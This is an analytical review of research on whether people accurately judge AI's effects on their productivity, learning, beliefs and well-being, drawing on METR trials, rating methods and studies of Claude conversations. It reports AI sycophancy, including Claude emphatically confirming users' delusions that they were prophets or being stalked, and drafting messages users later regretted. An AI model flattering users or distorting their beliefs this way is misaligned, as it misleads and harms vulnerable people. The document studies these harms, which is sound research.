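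The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times (1 would be a perfect match). But they misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so none could compare the two times.

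The 19% figure also came from the developers' own time reports. Reporting that Tuesday's bug took 95 minutes only requires remembering Tuesday, whereas estimating that AI saved a fifth of one's time requires combining memories of several tasks with a guess about how long they would have taken without AI. The trial replaced that guess with random assignment and found that AI slowed the developers down.

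The screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour on an AI attempt before discarding it. Another, who was using an unfamiliar feature, estimated that AI had saved three hours. A large saving like that may be easier to remember than many short waits, although the trial did not test this.

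The misjudgement probably prolonged the slowdown. The developers were free to stop using AI, so anyone who had noticed the slowdown and cared about speed could have ended it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to accept a slower pace. But the developers did not describe giving up speed for less effort, and said instead that they had been faster.

An earlier trial found an error in the other direction. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) timed programmers who were building a simple web server, some of them with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the Copilot users finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Researchers can't correct such estimates by subtracting a standard amount, because the size and even the direction of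 the error depend on the work.

Neither result shows how well the estimates distinguish people whom AI helped from people whom it slowed down, which is what tracking requires. Becker and colleagues think AI did speed up some of their 16 developers, but each developer completed only about 15 tasks, divided between two conditions, which is too few to check any one person's estimate.

### What had changed by 2026

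The tools in that trial are now several generations old. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results that METR (2026) published, the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

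The true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that would have shown it. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI for the pay METR offered, which it had cut to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

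METR treats the direction of the speed-up as known but its size as unknown, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the acceleration from newer models as material. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) avoided the problem of refusals by giving every participant an AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compared two AIs, this result doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

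The follow-up provides much less evidence about self-assessment, with no new comparison between developers' estimates after the work and the measured results. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6% across all tasks. This suggests that their forecasts contained some information, but it concerns expectations before the work rather than judgements after it.

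Today's users report large gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was under way, the median respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The trial doesn't refute these claims, because it studied different people doing different work and measured speed rather than value, but it is a reason to treat them with caution. METR's check of the most extreme answers is another. Seven respondents had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

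Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, attributes developers' misjudgement in the 2025 trial partly to inexperience with AI. If that is right, people who now use AI all day should judge its effect more accurately, though Kwa would still discount self-reports. The trial gives this explanation little support, since developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't.

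### Perceived and tested learning

Learning may be harder to judge than speed, because a finished essay looks the same whether or not its author could explain it. The most detailed comparison for learning suggests that people judge it fairly well. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment in which 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They were randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI. A week later, 205 of them took a ten-question test without help, and the students who had been allowed AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher, or a bit less than half a question.

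After the test, each student estimated their own score and the score they would have got in the other group. Those who had been allowed AI estimated that it had added 3.0 points on average, very close to the measured effect. Those who had not been allowed it estimated that it would have added 25.5. Trying the tool seems to have corrected an inflated expectation. In METR's trial, by contrast, developers' average estimate of time saved fell only from 24% to 20% after many hours of use.

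The form of the question may have helped the students, who estimated two concrete scores on a test they had just taken, whereas the developers summed up weeks of work. Yet both groups of students guessed that they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly, when the true average was 51%. Those who had used AI misjudged both scores by about the same amount, so the errors largely cancelled out when one score was subtracted from the other.

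An accurate average can also hide errors about individuals. Some students thought AI had made no difference and others thought it had helped a lot, but the average would be just as accurate if these answers had come from the wrong students. Some students did have a large difference to notice. The 9% of AI users who mainly had it write for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, writing without AI, they scored slightly below the control group, although with so few students this difference could be due to chance.

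Other studies found that AI made people overestimate how much they had learned. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), participants with access to a language model reported learning more than those without it, even after the researchers adjusted for improvement in test scores. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a trial in which pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than their classmates but thought they had learned as much.

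*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) shows that inflated judgements can still be informative. People who had worked with AI rated their success on a later, unaided round more highly than people who had never had help, but they did not reliably do better. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to have performed better, with a correlation of 0.41 among those who had used AI and 0.43 among the rest. Using AI had raised the ratings without noticeably weakening their relationship to performance. A researcher could use the ratings to rank participants within each group, but not to decide whether AI had helped.

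All these studies had an agreed measure, and people still misjudged the effect in most of them. None of them bears on values, because nobody asked the developers whether they would give up 19 minutes for an easier afternoon, or asked the pupils whether they wanted to be good at maths. The studies also don't show that people must be even worse at judging whether an influence was good for them. Ruth may well know better than any researcher that she misses her friend, even though she has no special access to how many minutes her letters would have taken without the assistant.

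### One rating at the end

Researchers who want a retrospective judgement usually ask for a single overall rating, such as satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a rating is easy to collect, but it leaves respondents to decide what to include. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, in which 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, while around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Satisfaction and reported time saved correlated at only 0.34. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving only half an hour a week, and more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied although they reported saving over two hours.

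Those engineers weren't necessarily confused. They may have valued having less tedious work, or disliked the code they got. But the 86% isn't evidence of time saved, and we can't tell from the rating alone what it is evidence of.

Small changes in wording also matter. In its survey, METR asked people what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI, and how long the same work would have taken them. Someone who would have produced half the value in a month should need about two months to produce all of it, but the answers to the two questions didn't match. Respondents had never observed either counterfactual, so they may have been working out an answer on the spot. Present mood, which Prati and Senik found influences memory, could also affect a single rating.

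### Many ratings along the way

Repeated sampling relies much less on memory. The researcher asks people at intervals, often at random times of day, how things are going at that moment, then adds up or averages the answers. Ruth, for example, might answer a short question on her phone three times a day for six weeks.

The totals that people remember differ from such records in a fairly regular way. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. The longer trial involved more pain in total, but 69% of people chose it when asked which they would rather repeat.

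Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern among colonoscopy patients in 1996. The patients rated their pain every minute during procedures that lasted 4 to 67 minutes. Their later overall ratings depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on the procedure's length. Psychologists call this the peak-end rule. In its simplest form, it predicts that people remember an experience as the average of its most intense and final moments.

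Suppose Ruth rates her frustration with the assistant in three sessions as 2, 8 and 8 out of 10. Her total frustration is 18, and the rule predicts that she will remember a frustration of 8. If she rates a fourth session 4, the total rises to 22, but the prediction falls to 6, the average of her highest rating, 8, and her last, 4. A survey sent the day after a good session would therefore give a different result from one sent the day after a bad session.

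The peak-end rule is only an approximation. Balca Alaybek and colleagues pooled the research in 2022 and found that the average of people's moment-by-moment ratings predicted their overall ratings about as well as the peak and end did. Much of the evidence also concerns experiences that last minutes or hours, while six weeks of using an assistant has no clear final moment.

It is also debatable whether a departure from the total is a mistake. Kahneman thought there was a strong case for treating the sum of the moments as the true measure of how an experience went. But Ruth may care more about how the conversation with her brother ended than about a dull fortnight of preparing for it, and she may stand by that on reflection. Repeated sampling also has errors, because people skip prompts when they are busy or upset, and frequent questions can change the behaviour being studied. Each rating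 is made in the moment, so collecting more of them would not capture anything that became clear only later.

### Re-rating the earlier self

In a retrospective pretest, people rate themselves at the end of a period, both as they are now and as they were at the start. Researchers often use this method when they have no ratings from the start, but it is most revealing when they do, because the original and retrospective ratings often disagree.

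Suppose Ruth rates her letter-writing at 4 out of 7 before she starts using the assistant and at 5 six weeks later. Looking back, she now rates her earlier writing at 3. Her gain is 1 point measured from the original rating (5 − 4) and 2 points measured from the revised one (5 − 3).

One explanation is that she now understands the scale differently. Before, she thought a good letter was one without spelling mistakes. She has since seen letters that break bad news about a pet clearly and kindly, and she realises how far hers fell short. Howard and colleagues inferred this kind of change, called response shift, in their dogmatism course. If it explains the discrepancy, the gain of 2 is correct. Her old 4 is worth 3 on her new scale, and if the whole scale has moved by one point, her present 5 would have been a 6 on the old one. The gain is then 2 on either scale (5 − 3 or 6 − 4). The researcher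 got a gain of 1 only by subtracting a rating on the old scale from a rating on the new one.

The other explanation is that her standard hasn't changed, but she has reconstructed her memory from her belief that AI improves people's writing. In that case the extra point is an artefact, and the original ratings give the better estimate.

In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross assigned students either to a study-skills course or to its waiting list. Afterwards, those who had taken the course remembered rating their skills lower than they actually had, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not improve participants' grades, but if asked to look back, they would have reported progress.

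A researcher can separate the two explanations by collecting more than Ruth's ratings of herself. These three checks point in different directions depending on which is right:

| Check | If her standard changed | If her memory was rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| She rates the same letter, by a colleague, at the start and at the end | Lower rating the second time | About the same rating |
| She tries to recall the number she gave herself at the start | "4, but I was too generous" | "3" |
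| Graders who don't know the dates score letters that users wrote unaided before and after | Scores match the revised gains better | Scores match the original gains better |

The colleague's letter is the most direct check on Ruth's standard, because the letter can't have changed. The check using graders requires a group of users, since one person's letters can't show which set of ratings matches the graders' scores better. The recall check is the weakest, since Ruth might correctly remember giving herself a 4 and still call it too generous only because she expects to have improved.

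The two explanations can also both be true, with each accounting for half a point. Revisions can also make the gain look smaller, as Bill, the radiotherapy patient, did with his.

These checks would not settle much for Frances. She now cares about different things, so she could rate her January life a 3 after once rating it a 7, even if she remembered that life perfectly and used the scale the same way. Graders could tell a researcher whether Ruth's letters had improved, but there is no equivalent panel to judge how much a board seat is worth.

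### Regret and price

Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published the Decision Regret Scale in 2003 for patients who had chosen a treatment. It asks people how far they agree with five statements about their decision: that it was right, that they regret it, that they would make it again, that it did them a lot of harm, and that it was wise. The researcher scores each answer from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more regret, then averages the five scores, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 25 to get a result from 0 to 100. Someone who mildly favours their decision on every item averages 2 and scores 25.

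Most people score low on the scale. A systematic review by Maria Margarita Becerra Pérez and colleagues (2016) found an average of roughly 16 out of 100 across studies of health decisions. Perhaps most of those decisions were good, but people also tend to defend what they have already chosen, and the scale can't distinguish between these explanations. When nearly everyone scores close to zero, it also does little to separate people who would endorse their choice on reflection from people who wouldn't.

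Scores also depend on luck. A patient who chose carefully and then had a rare complication may report more regret than one who chose carelessly and recovered. Applying the scale to AI is difficult for another reason, which is that it can only be used to measure regret about a decision. The five statements make sense for Ruth's decision to speak to her brother, but not for the end of her phone calls to her friend, because she never decided to stop calling.

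Researchers can also ask users how much money they would demand to give up the assistant for a month. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a method in 1964 that gives people a financial reason to answer honestly. The user names the lowest price she would accept, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she receives the drawn amount and loses access for the month. Otherwise she keeps the assistant and receives nothing.

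If £40 is the least she would accept to give up the assistant, she does best by asking for £40. If she asks for £60 and the draw is £50, she misses a payment she would have been glad to take. If she asks for £30 and the draw is £35, she has to give up the assistant for less than it is worth to her.

People tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 for it, while people who could choose between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.12. The price a current user would demand to give up an assistant may be similarly inflated. It will also include compensation for the trouble of going back to old methods, which is little evidence of whether adopting the new ones was a good idea. A smoker might demand a lot of money to go a month without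 cigarettes and still wish they had never started. Studies that actually pay people to stop using a service can at least observe how they feel once they have stopped.

METR asked survey respondents a hypothetical version of the question, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries and some people gave figures above their entire pay. Employers also get most of the benefit of faster work, so what an employee would pay for a tool is a poor guide to how much it adds. METR would like to ask again with a real chance that respondents lose access.

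### Re-rating after disclosure

The method closest to reflective endorsement is to ask for a rating, tell the person how the AI influenced them, and ask for the rating again. This gives the person some of the information that most tests of endorsement require, and it resembles Christman's question of how someone would react to learning how their own desire developed. If Ruth approved of the assistant until she learned that it had repeatedly discouraged her from phoning her friend, her first rating depended on not knowing about that influence.

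The second answer can also be wrong, because some people adjust too little and others too much. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard found too little adjustment in a 1975 experiment. Students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. Even after the researchers admitted that the scores were invented, students given high scores rated their own ability higher than students given low scores rated theirs. A fuller explanation that described this tendency removed most of the effect. A one-sentence disclosure might similarly leave Ruth's first impression largely in place.

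Others may adjust too much because they take the disclosure as a hint that they ought to object. METR's staff are an informal example. They knew about the 2025 trial, and in the 2026 survey they reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the view that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, but says they may have given the old result too much weight, or their work may differ from other people's.

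A trial could test whether telling users about steering improves their judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Half the users would have an assistant that steered them and half would have one that didn't. Everyone would then read the same explanation of how steering works and look through their own logs. If 40% of the steered users withdrew their approval and only 5% of the others did, the explanation and logs would have helped people recognise what had happened to them. If 20% of each group withdrew it, users would have become more suspicious without getting better at telling whether they had been steered.

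## Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

Some users return to a conversation and tell the assistant, unprompted, that they wish they had ignored its advice. Sharma and colleagues looked for such remarks in real conversations with Claude, and compared how often users gave different kinds of conversation a thumbs-up. Their results suggest that people often approve of conversations that could mislead them. The study is weaker evidence about whether people recognise this afterwards, because the researchers chose some of the cases they compared because users had expressed regret.

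### Distortions of belief, value and action

The study calls a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, moves their value judgements away from what they actually value, or leads them to act against their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species (reality distortion). She might instead have the facts right but give way, without noticing, to pressure to put economic needs first (value judgement distortion). Or she might submit a public comment drafted by the AI because she is short of time, even though it doesn't reflect her position (action distortion).

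A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured distortion potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. They compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which creates potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. Similarly, someone who has Claude write a message to his sister and sends it word for word has handed over a personal decision, but the message may express exactly what he meant.

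Distortion is actualised when the user adopts a false belief, judges by values that aren't their own, or acts against their values. The evidence had to come from the user's messages, such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said".

### A week of conversations in December 2025

The main sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out routine uses such as debugging code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of potential in these from none to severe, then checked conversations rated moderate or severe for signs of actualised distortion. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations.

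| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude told users that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were stalking them. Users usually raised a suspicion themselves, Claude emphatically agreed, and they built on its agreement. In cases involving value judgements and actions, users also mostly requested what Claude gave them, such as a verdict on a partner's character or the exact wording of a break-up message.

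The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations. By this measure, Ruth's letters to clients would carry little risk, but her questions about her brother would carry a good deal more.

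Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy, or excessive agreement, in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. These rates may already be out of date, because Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. When tested on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was half as likely as Opus 4.6 to be sycophantic about relationships.

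The classification was also fairly rough. As a check, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 matched those ratings exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. For actualised distortion, the researchers had only a handful of real examples to check against. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), which describes outside researchers' use of the same analysis tool, warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations.

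A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a LessWrong post about the study, suspected that mistakes could outnumber real cases at such low rates. The model classified only 1 in 2,100 conversations as containing actualised reality distortion, so the false positive rate can't be higher than that. But this doesn't show how many of those classifications were correct.

### Approval in the rated conversations

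To study users' ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which a user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were favourable. People choose whether to rate, and they probably do so more often when a conversation has gone unusually well or badly, so the frequency of distortion in this sample can't be compared with the December figures.

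Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, whatever the kind of distortion. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or judged by values that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

The favourable and unfavourable ratings came from different conversations, so the data don't show that any user moved from approval to regret. Anthropic's summary of the study describes the pattern as a reversal, and as a gap between how users perceive these conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. That is a natural reading, but users who later regretted a message may have been delighted with it when Claude wrote it, or they may have been doubtful all along. Distinguishing these possibilities would require two ratings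 of the same conversation, like those Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected.

Timing may also have inflated the approval of conversations with distortion potential. These conversations became more common over the period, especially after May 2025, while the share of favourable ratings in the whole sample rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Conversations with distortion potential therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, but the researchers compared them with the average for the whole period. Timing can explain only a small difference, because even the months with the highest ratings were just 3.9 points above that average. The same caveat applies to conversations with signs of false beliefs, which were most frequent in the summer of 2025. Timing can't explain the low approval that accompanied regret.

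The ratings also don't show what users liked about the answers. The pattern was similar across topics, so generous ratings of conversations about relationships can't alone explain it. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. They may have enjoyed the warmth or the decisiveness, and might have liked an equally warm answer that disagreed with them.

The study contains one more hint, though a weak one, that users prefer such conversations. In months when mental health made up a larger share of the rated conversations, more of the conversations on that topic had distortion potential (a correlation of 0.92). For software development the correlation was −0.92. The hint is weak because any two things that rise steadily over the same 14 months will be correlated.

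### Regret in the definitions

Conversations with actualised action distortion got low approval partly because of how the researchers defined it. A conversation counted only if the user had done something because of Claude and also expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that the action hadn't reflected their own judgement. A user who did the same thing and was pleased with it didn't count. The definition therefore selected unhappy users, who gave fewer thumbs-up, and the researchers themselves attribute this to regret.

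The analysis covered each conversation only up to the message the user rated, so any regret it found came before the rating. A user who writes "you made me do stupid things" and then clicks thumbs-down is expressing the same feeling both times.

The definition used for false beliefs raised approval. A user could qualify by declaring a new conviction, for instance by thanking Claude for opening their eyes, and people who have just thanked an assistant tend to rate it well. Users who regretted being taken in would also have qualified, but most of these users still believed what Claude had told them.

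The study therefore doesn't establish that people are better at recognising bad actions than false beliefs. A fair comparison would include everyone who sent a message Claude had drafted and everyone who adopted a false belief from it, however they felt afterwards. The study does show that some people adopt beliefs that look plainly false and approve of the conversation that led them there. A developer relying on in-the-moment ratings would miss these cases. Opus 4.5 judged whether each belief was false from only the user's account. It was presumably right about users who believed they were Galactic Commanders, but less reliable about whether a user's former girlfriend still had feelings for him.

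The definition of actualised value judgement distortion comes closest to reflective endorsement. It required that the user had adopted a value from Claude and later disowned it because of how they had acquired it, and it excluded people who had thought a new view over and made it their own. The researchers found no such case in the December sample. They had also found none to test their criteria on during development, so the low approval they report for this group in the rated sample depends on an untested classifier.

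Frances would not have counted as a case in either version of her conversations, because she is glad that she now puts her family first, and the definition includes only preference changes that the user disowns. Finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations is therefore almost no evidence about how often Claude changes what people value.

### What regret reveals, and what silence leaves open

Suppose the assistant wrote Ruth's first message to her brother and she sent it unchanged, though on reflection she would have found it cold. If he blocks her number that evening, she may go back to the conversation and complain that the message wasn't really from her. If he blocks her a week later, she may be just as sorry but see no point in telling a chatbot. If he replies politely and keeps his distance, she may never connect this with the message. The assistant's influence is equally bad in all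 three cases, but the transcript would show evidence of it only in the first.

Regret expressed in a conversation can be strong evidence that a user would reject the assistant's influence on reflection, even when silence is only weak evidence that they wouldn't. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who act on an assistant's advice, 100 would reject its influence on reflection. Ten of those 100 express regret in the conversation, as does one of the other 900, who is upset about something else. The chance that a person would reject the influence is therefore 91% (10 of 11) among those who express regret, up from 10% in the whole group. Among the 989 who express none, it falls only to 9.1% (90 of 989).

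Real expressions of regret are probably less reliable than the one in this example. Many of the users regretted their message at once, sometimes in tears, rather than on reflection. One of them might be relieved a month later that the relationship was over. Luck also affects these reports, as it does scores on the Decision Regret Scale. A user's complaint that a message drafted by Claude had damaged a relationship met the criteria, but the same message might have caused no regret if the other person had been in a better mood. The criteria excluded deliberate choices that merely turned out badly, but these must be hard to identify when the only evidence is a few angry lines.

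Other remarks depend less on how things turned out. Users who said of a message "it wasn't me" were objecting that it didn't express what they thought, which resembles the alienation in Christman's test. The criteria for actions also covered people who kept using Claude against their own wishes. These people are much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, which is good evidence that they don't endorse the habit.

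People can't regret a mistake they haven't discovered, and some mistakes are much easier to discover than others. In the December conversations, distorted beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt. If Claude wrongly convinces a user that a colleague despises her, she may avoid him for years without learning otherwise, and might even take his growing coolness as proof.

Illness can also stop people from discovering that a chatbot has harmed them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports of mental-health harm that people linked to chatbots. The affected people wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Loss of insight, or failure to recognise one's own delusions as delusions, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the reports by others.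 Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who lack insight are less able to recognise or report what is happening to them, though families may also be more likely to report the most serious cases. The two sets of reports described different people, so they don't show a relative and a patient disagreeing about the same events.

Everyone who reported on their own behalf had already connected the chatbot with some harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom had also made this connection, since the researchers recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Studies that recruit this way can describe the harm in detail, but they will mostly miss people who were harmed and are still grateful for the chatbot's influence.

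Users also often let ordinary failures pass without comment. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model look for failures in 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many of the conversations ended after a single request and answer, so they included no later message in which the user could have objected. In longer conversations, users still gave no sign of a problem in 50% of failures.

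Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The newer models failed much less often, but the classifier still labelled most of their failures invisible. No user saw those answers, so this part of the study can't show how people would have reacted.

Sharma and colleagues say that their figures for actualised distortion are probably a lower bound, since some users act on advice, regret it and never come back to say so. This is true as long as few of the cases they found were misclassified. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see regret expressed in a later conversation or a habit that formed over many short ones. In its guidance study, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and proposed interviewing users some time after they had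 received advice.

### Would a preference model choose the same responses?

If users approve of conversations with distortion potential, training an assistant on user approval might produce more of them. Developers often use a preference model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of several responses they would prefer. Its scores then serve as a reward in training the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

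The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user who wanted the assistant to confirm a belief, give a moral verdict or make a decision. They kept the 360 that most readily drew disempowering answers from a model instructed to validate everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without that instruction, then wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each response supported or resisted the distortion.

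The preference model picked the response it scored highest from sets of up to 32. Its preferences have more effect when the set is larger, so the share of disempowering responses among its picks should have risen with set size if it tended to score them higher than other responses, or fallen if it scored them lower. The share did not change substantially. For comparison, the researchers simulated one selector that always picked a disempowering response when one was available and another that always avoided them.

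The near-neutral result is mildly reassuring because it suggests this preference model had not simply adopted the tastes shown in users' ratings. It also means that using the model to select responses would do little to remove the problem. The 360 conversations were designed to provoke bad answers, so the result doesn't show how often training would go wrong on ordinary requests.

A preference model that is neutral on average can still strongly prefer one response in an individual case. In one of the published examples, an invented user is tired, hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One response orders him to stop work and eat, then work on his report for 45 minutes. The other also advises eating first, but adds that he knows his situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14,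 although the grader had marked the first as disempowering.

The preference model was not obviously wrong. Many hungry people would be glad, both that evening and on reflection, to have been told to go and eat. The researchers also found that the grader was inconsistent, and in some cases it rated responses with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". People would therefore not necessarily come to reject a response that the grader marked as disempowering. The users in this experiment were invented, so nobody could ask them a week later which response they would rather have had.

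## Personal advice followed over two to three weeks

Transcripts usually end before anyone has tried the advice in them. Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, therefore ran a trial in which people got advice from an AI, and questioned them again two to three weeks later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, first reported on 2,302 British adults who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper's fourth version, from August 2026, covers 6,474 adults and adds Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. 山下 (2026) describes this larger trial for the Japanese news site ITmedia in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*.

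Participants answered questionnaires about their mood and well-being and chose a topic: health, careers or relationships. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem related to that topic with an AI for 20 minutes. A control group discussed a hobby or interest instead. Everyone repeated the questionnaires right after the conversation and again at the follow-up, when they also said whether they had followed the AI's advice.

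### How many people followed the advice

In the larger trial, 74.6% to 79.3% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of those who had discussed a hobby. *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a page on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ, adds figures by topic and severity, most of which are close to the first results.

| Share who followed the advice | First stage (2,302 people) | Larger trial (6,474 people) |
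|---|---|---|
| Personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6–79.3% |
| Hobby or interest | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Health | 73.0% | 70.9% |
| Relationships | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| Careers | 64.8% | 61.4% |
| Very severe problems | 62% | about 64% |
| High-stakes advice | over 60% | over 65% |

The rates by topic are all below the overall rate for personal problems, presumably because the researchers calculated the topic rates from a different set of participants.

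The main change in the findings concerned the stakes of the advice. An AI model graded how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. In the first stage, none of this made a clear difference to whether people followed the advice, and Luettgau and colleagues concluded that users did not adjust their reliance to the stakes. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, people in the larger trial were slightly less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, though most still did. The first estimate pointed in the same direction but was not distinguishable from zero, so the larger sample probably revealed a small decline that the smaller one had missed.

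Following the advice wasn't necessarily gullible, because it was mostly reasonable. A second AI model checked every reply and replaced potentially harmful ones before participants saw them. It replaced few replies, although the share rose from 0.09% in the first stage to 0.33% in the larger trial. The trial therefore can't show whether people would have turned down bad advice.

The rates also don't measure how often the AI influenced anyone. Someone who had been meaning to see a doctor about her knee, and went after the AI suggested it, could truthfully say she had followed its advice. Participants also reported their own behaviour to the researchers who had arranged the advice, so some may have exaggerated. In the first stage, people were somewhat more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising. This suggests they weren't only doing what they had already planned, though it is only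 a correlation.

### Later well-being and perceived benefit

Straight after the conversation, well-being rose in both groups, but less among people who had discussed a personal problem than among those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, it had returned to roughly its original level in both groups, and the difference had disappeared. In the first stage, the gap was 0.09 straight after the conversation and 0.02 at the follow-up (interval from 0.07 in favour of hobbies to 0.04 in favour of personal advice), on a score where 1 is roughly a standard deviation. The claim in the first paper's abstract that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being" is relative to talking about hobbies.

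Any lasting difference after a 20-minute conversation would have been surprising. The well-being score combined 90 questions about mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, social life and work, and people's rankings barely changed across the three measurements (correlations of at least 0.89). Advice that got someone through an awkward meeting with her manager could have been useful without changing such a broad score. The result also applies only to a single conversation with a general-purpose model. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) gave distressed women in Mexico six months' access to an AI app designed for mental health, and the women's mental health improved by 0.3 standard deviations (*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*).

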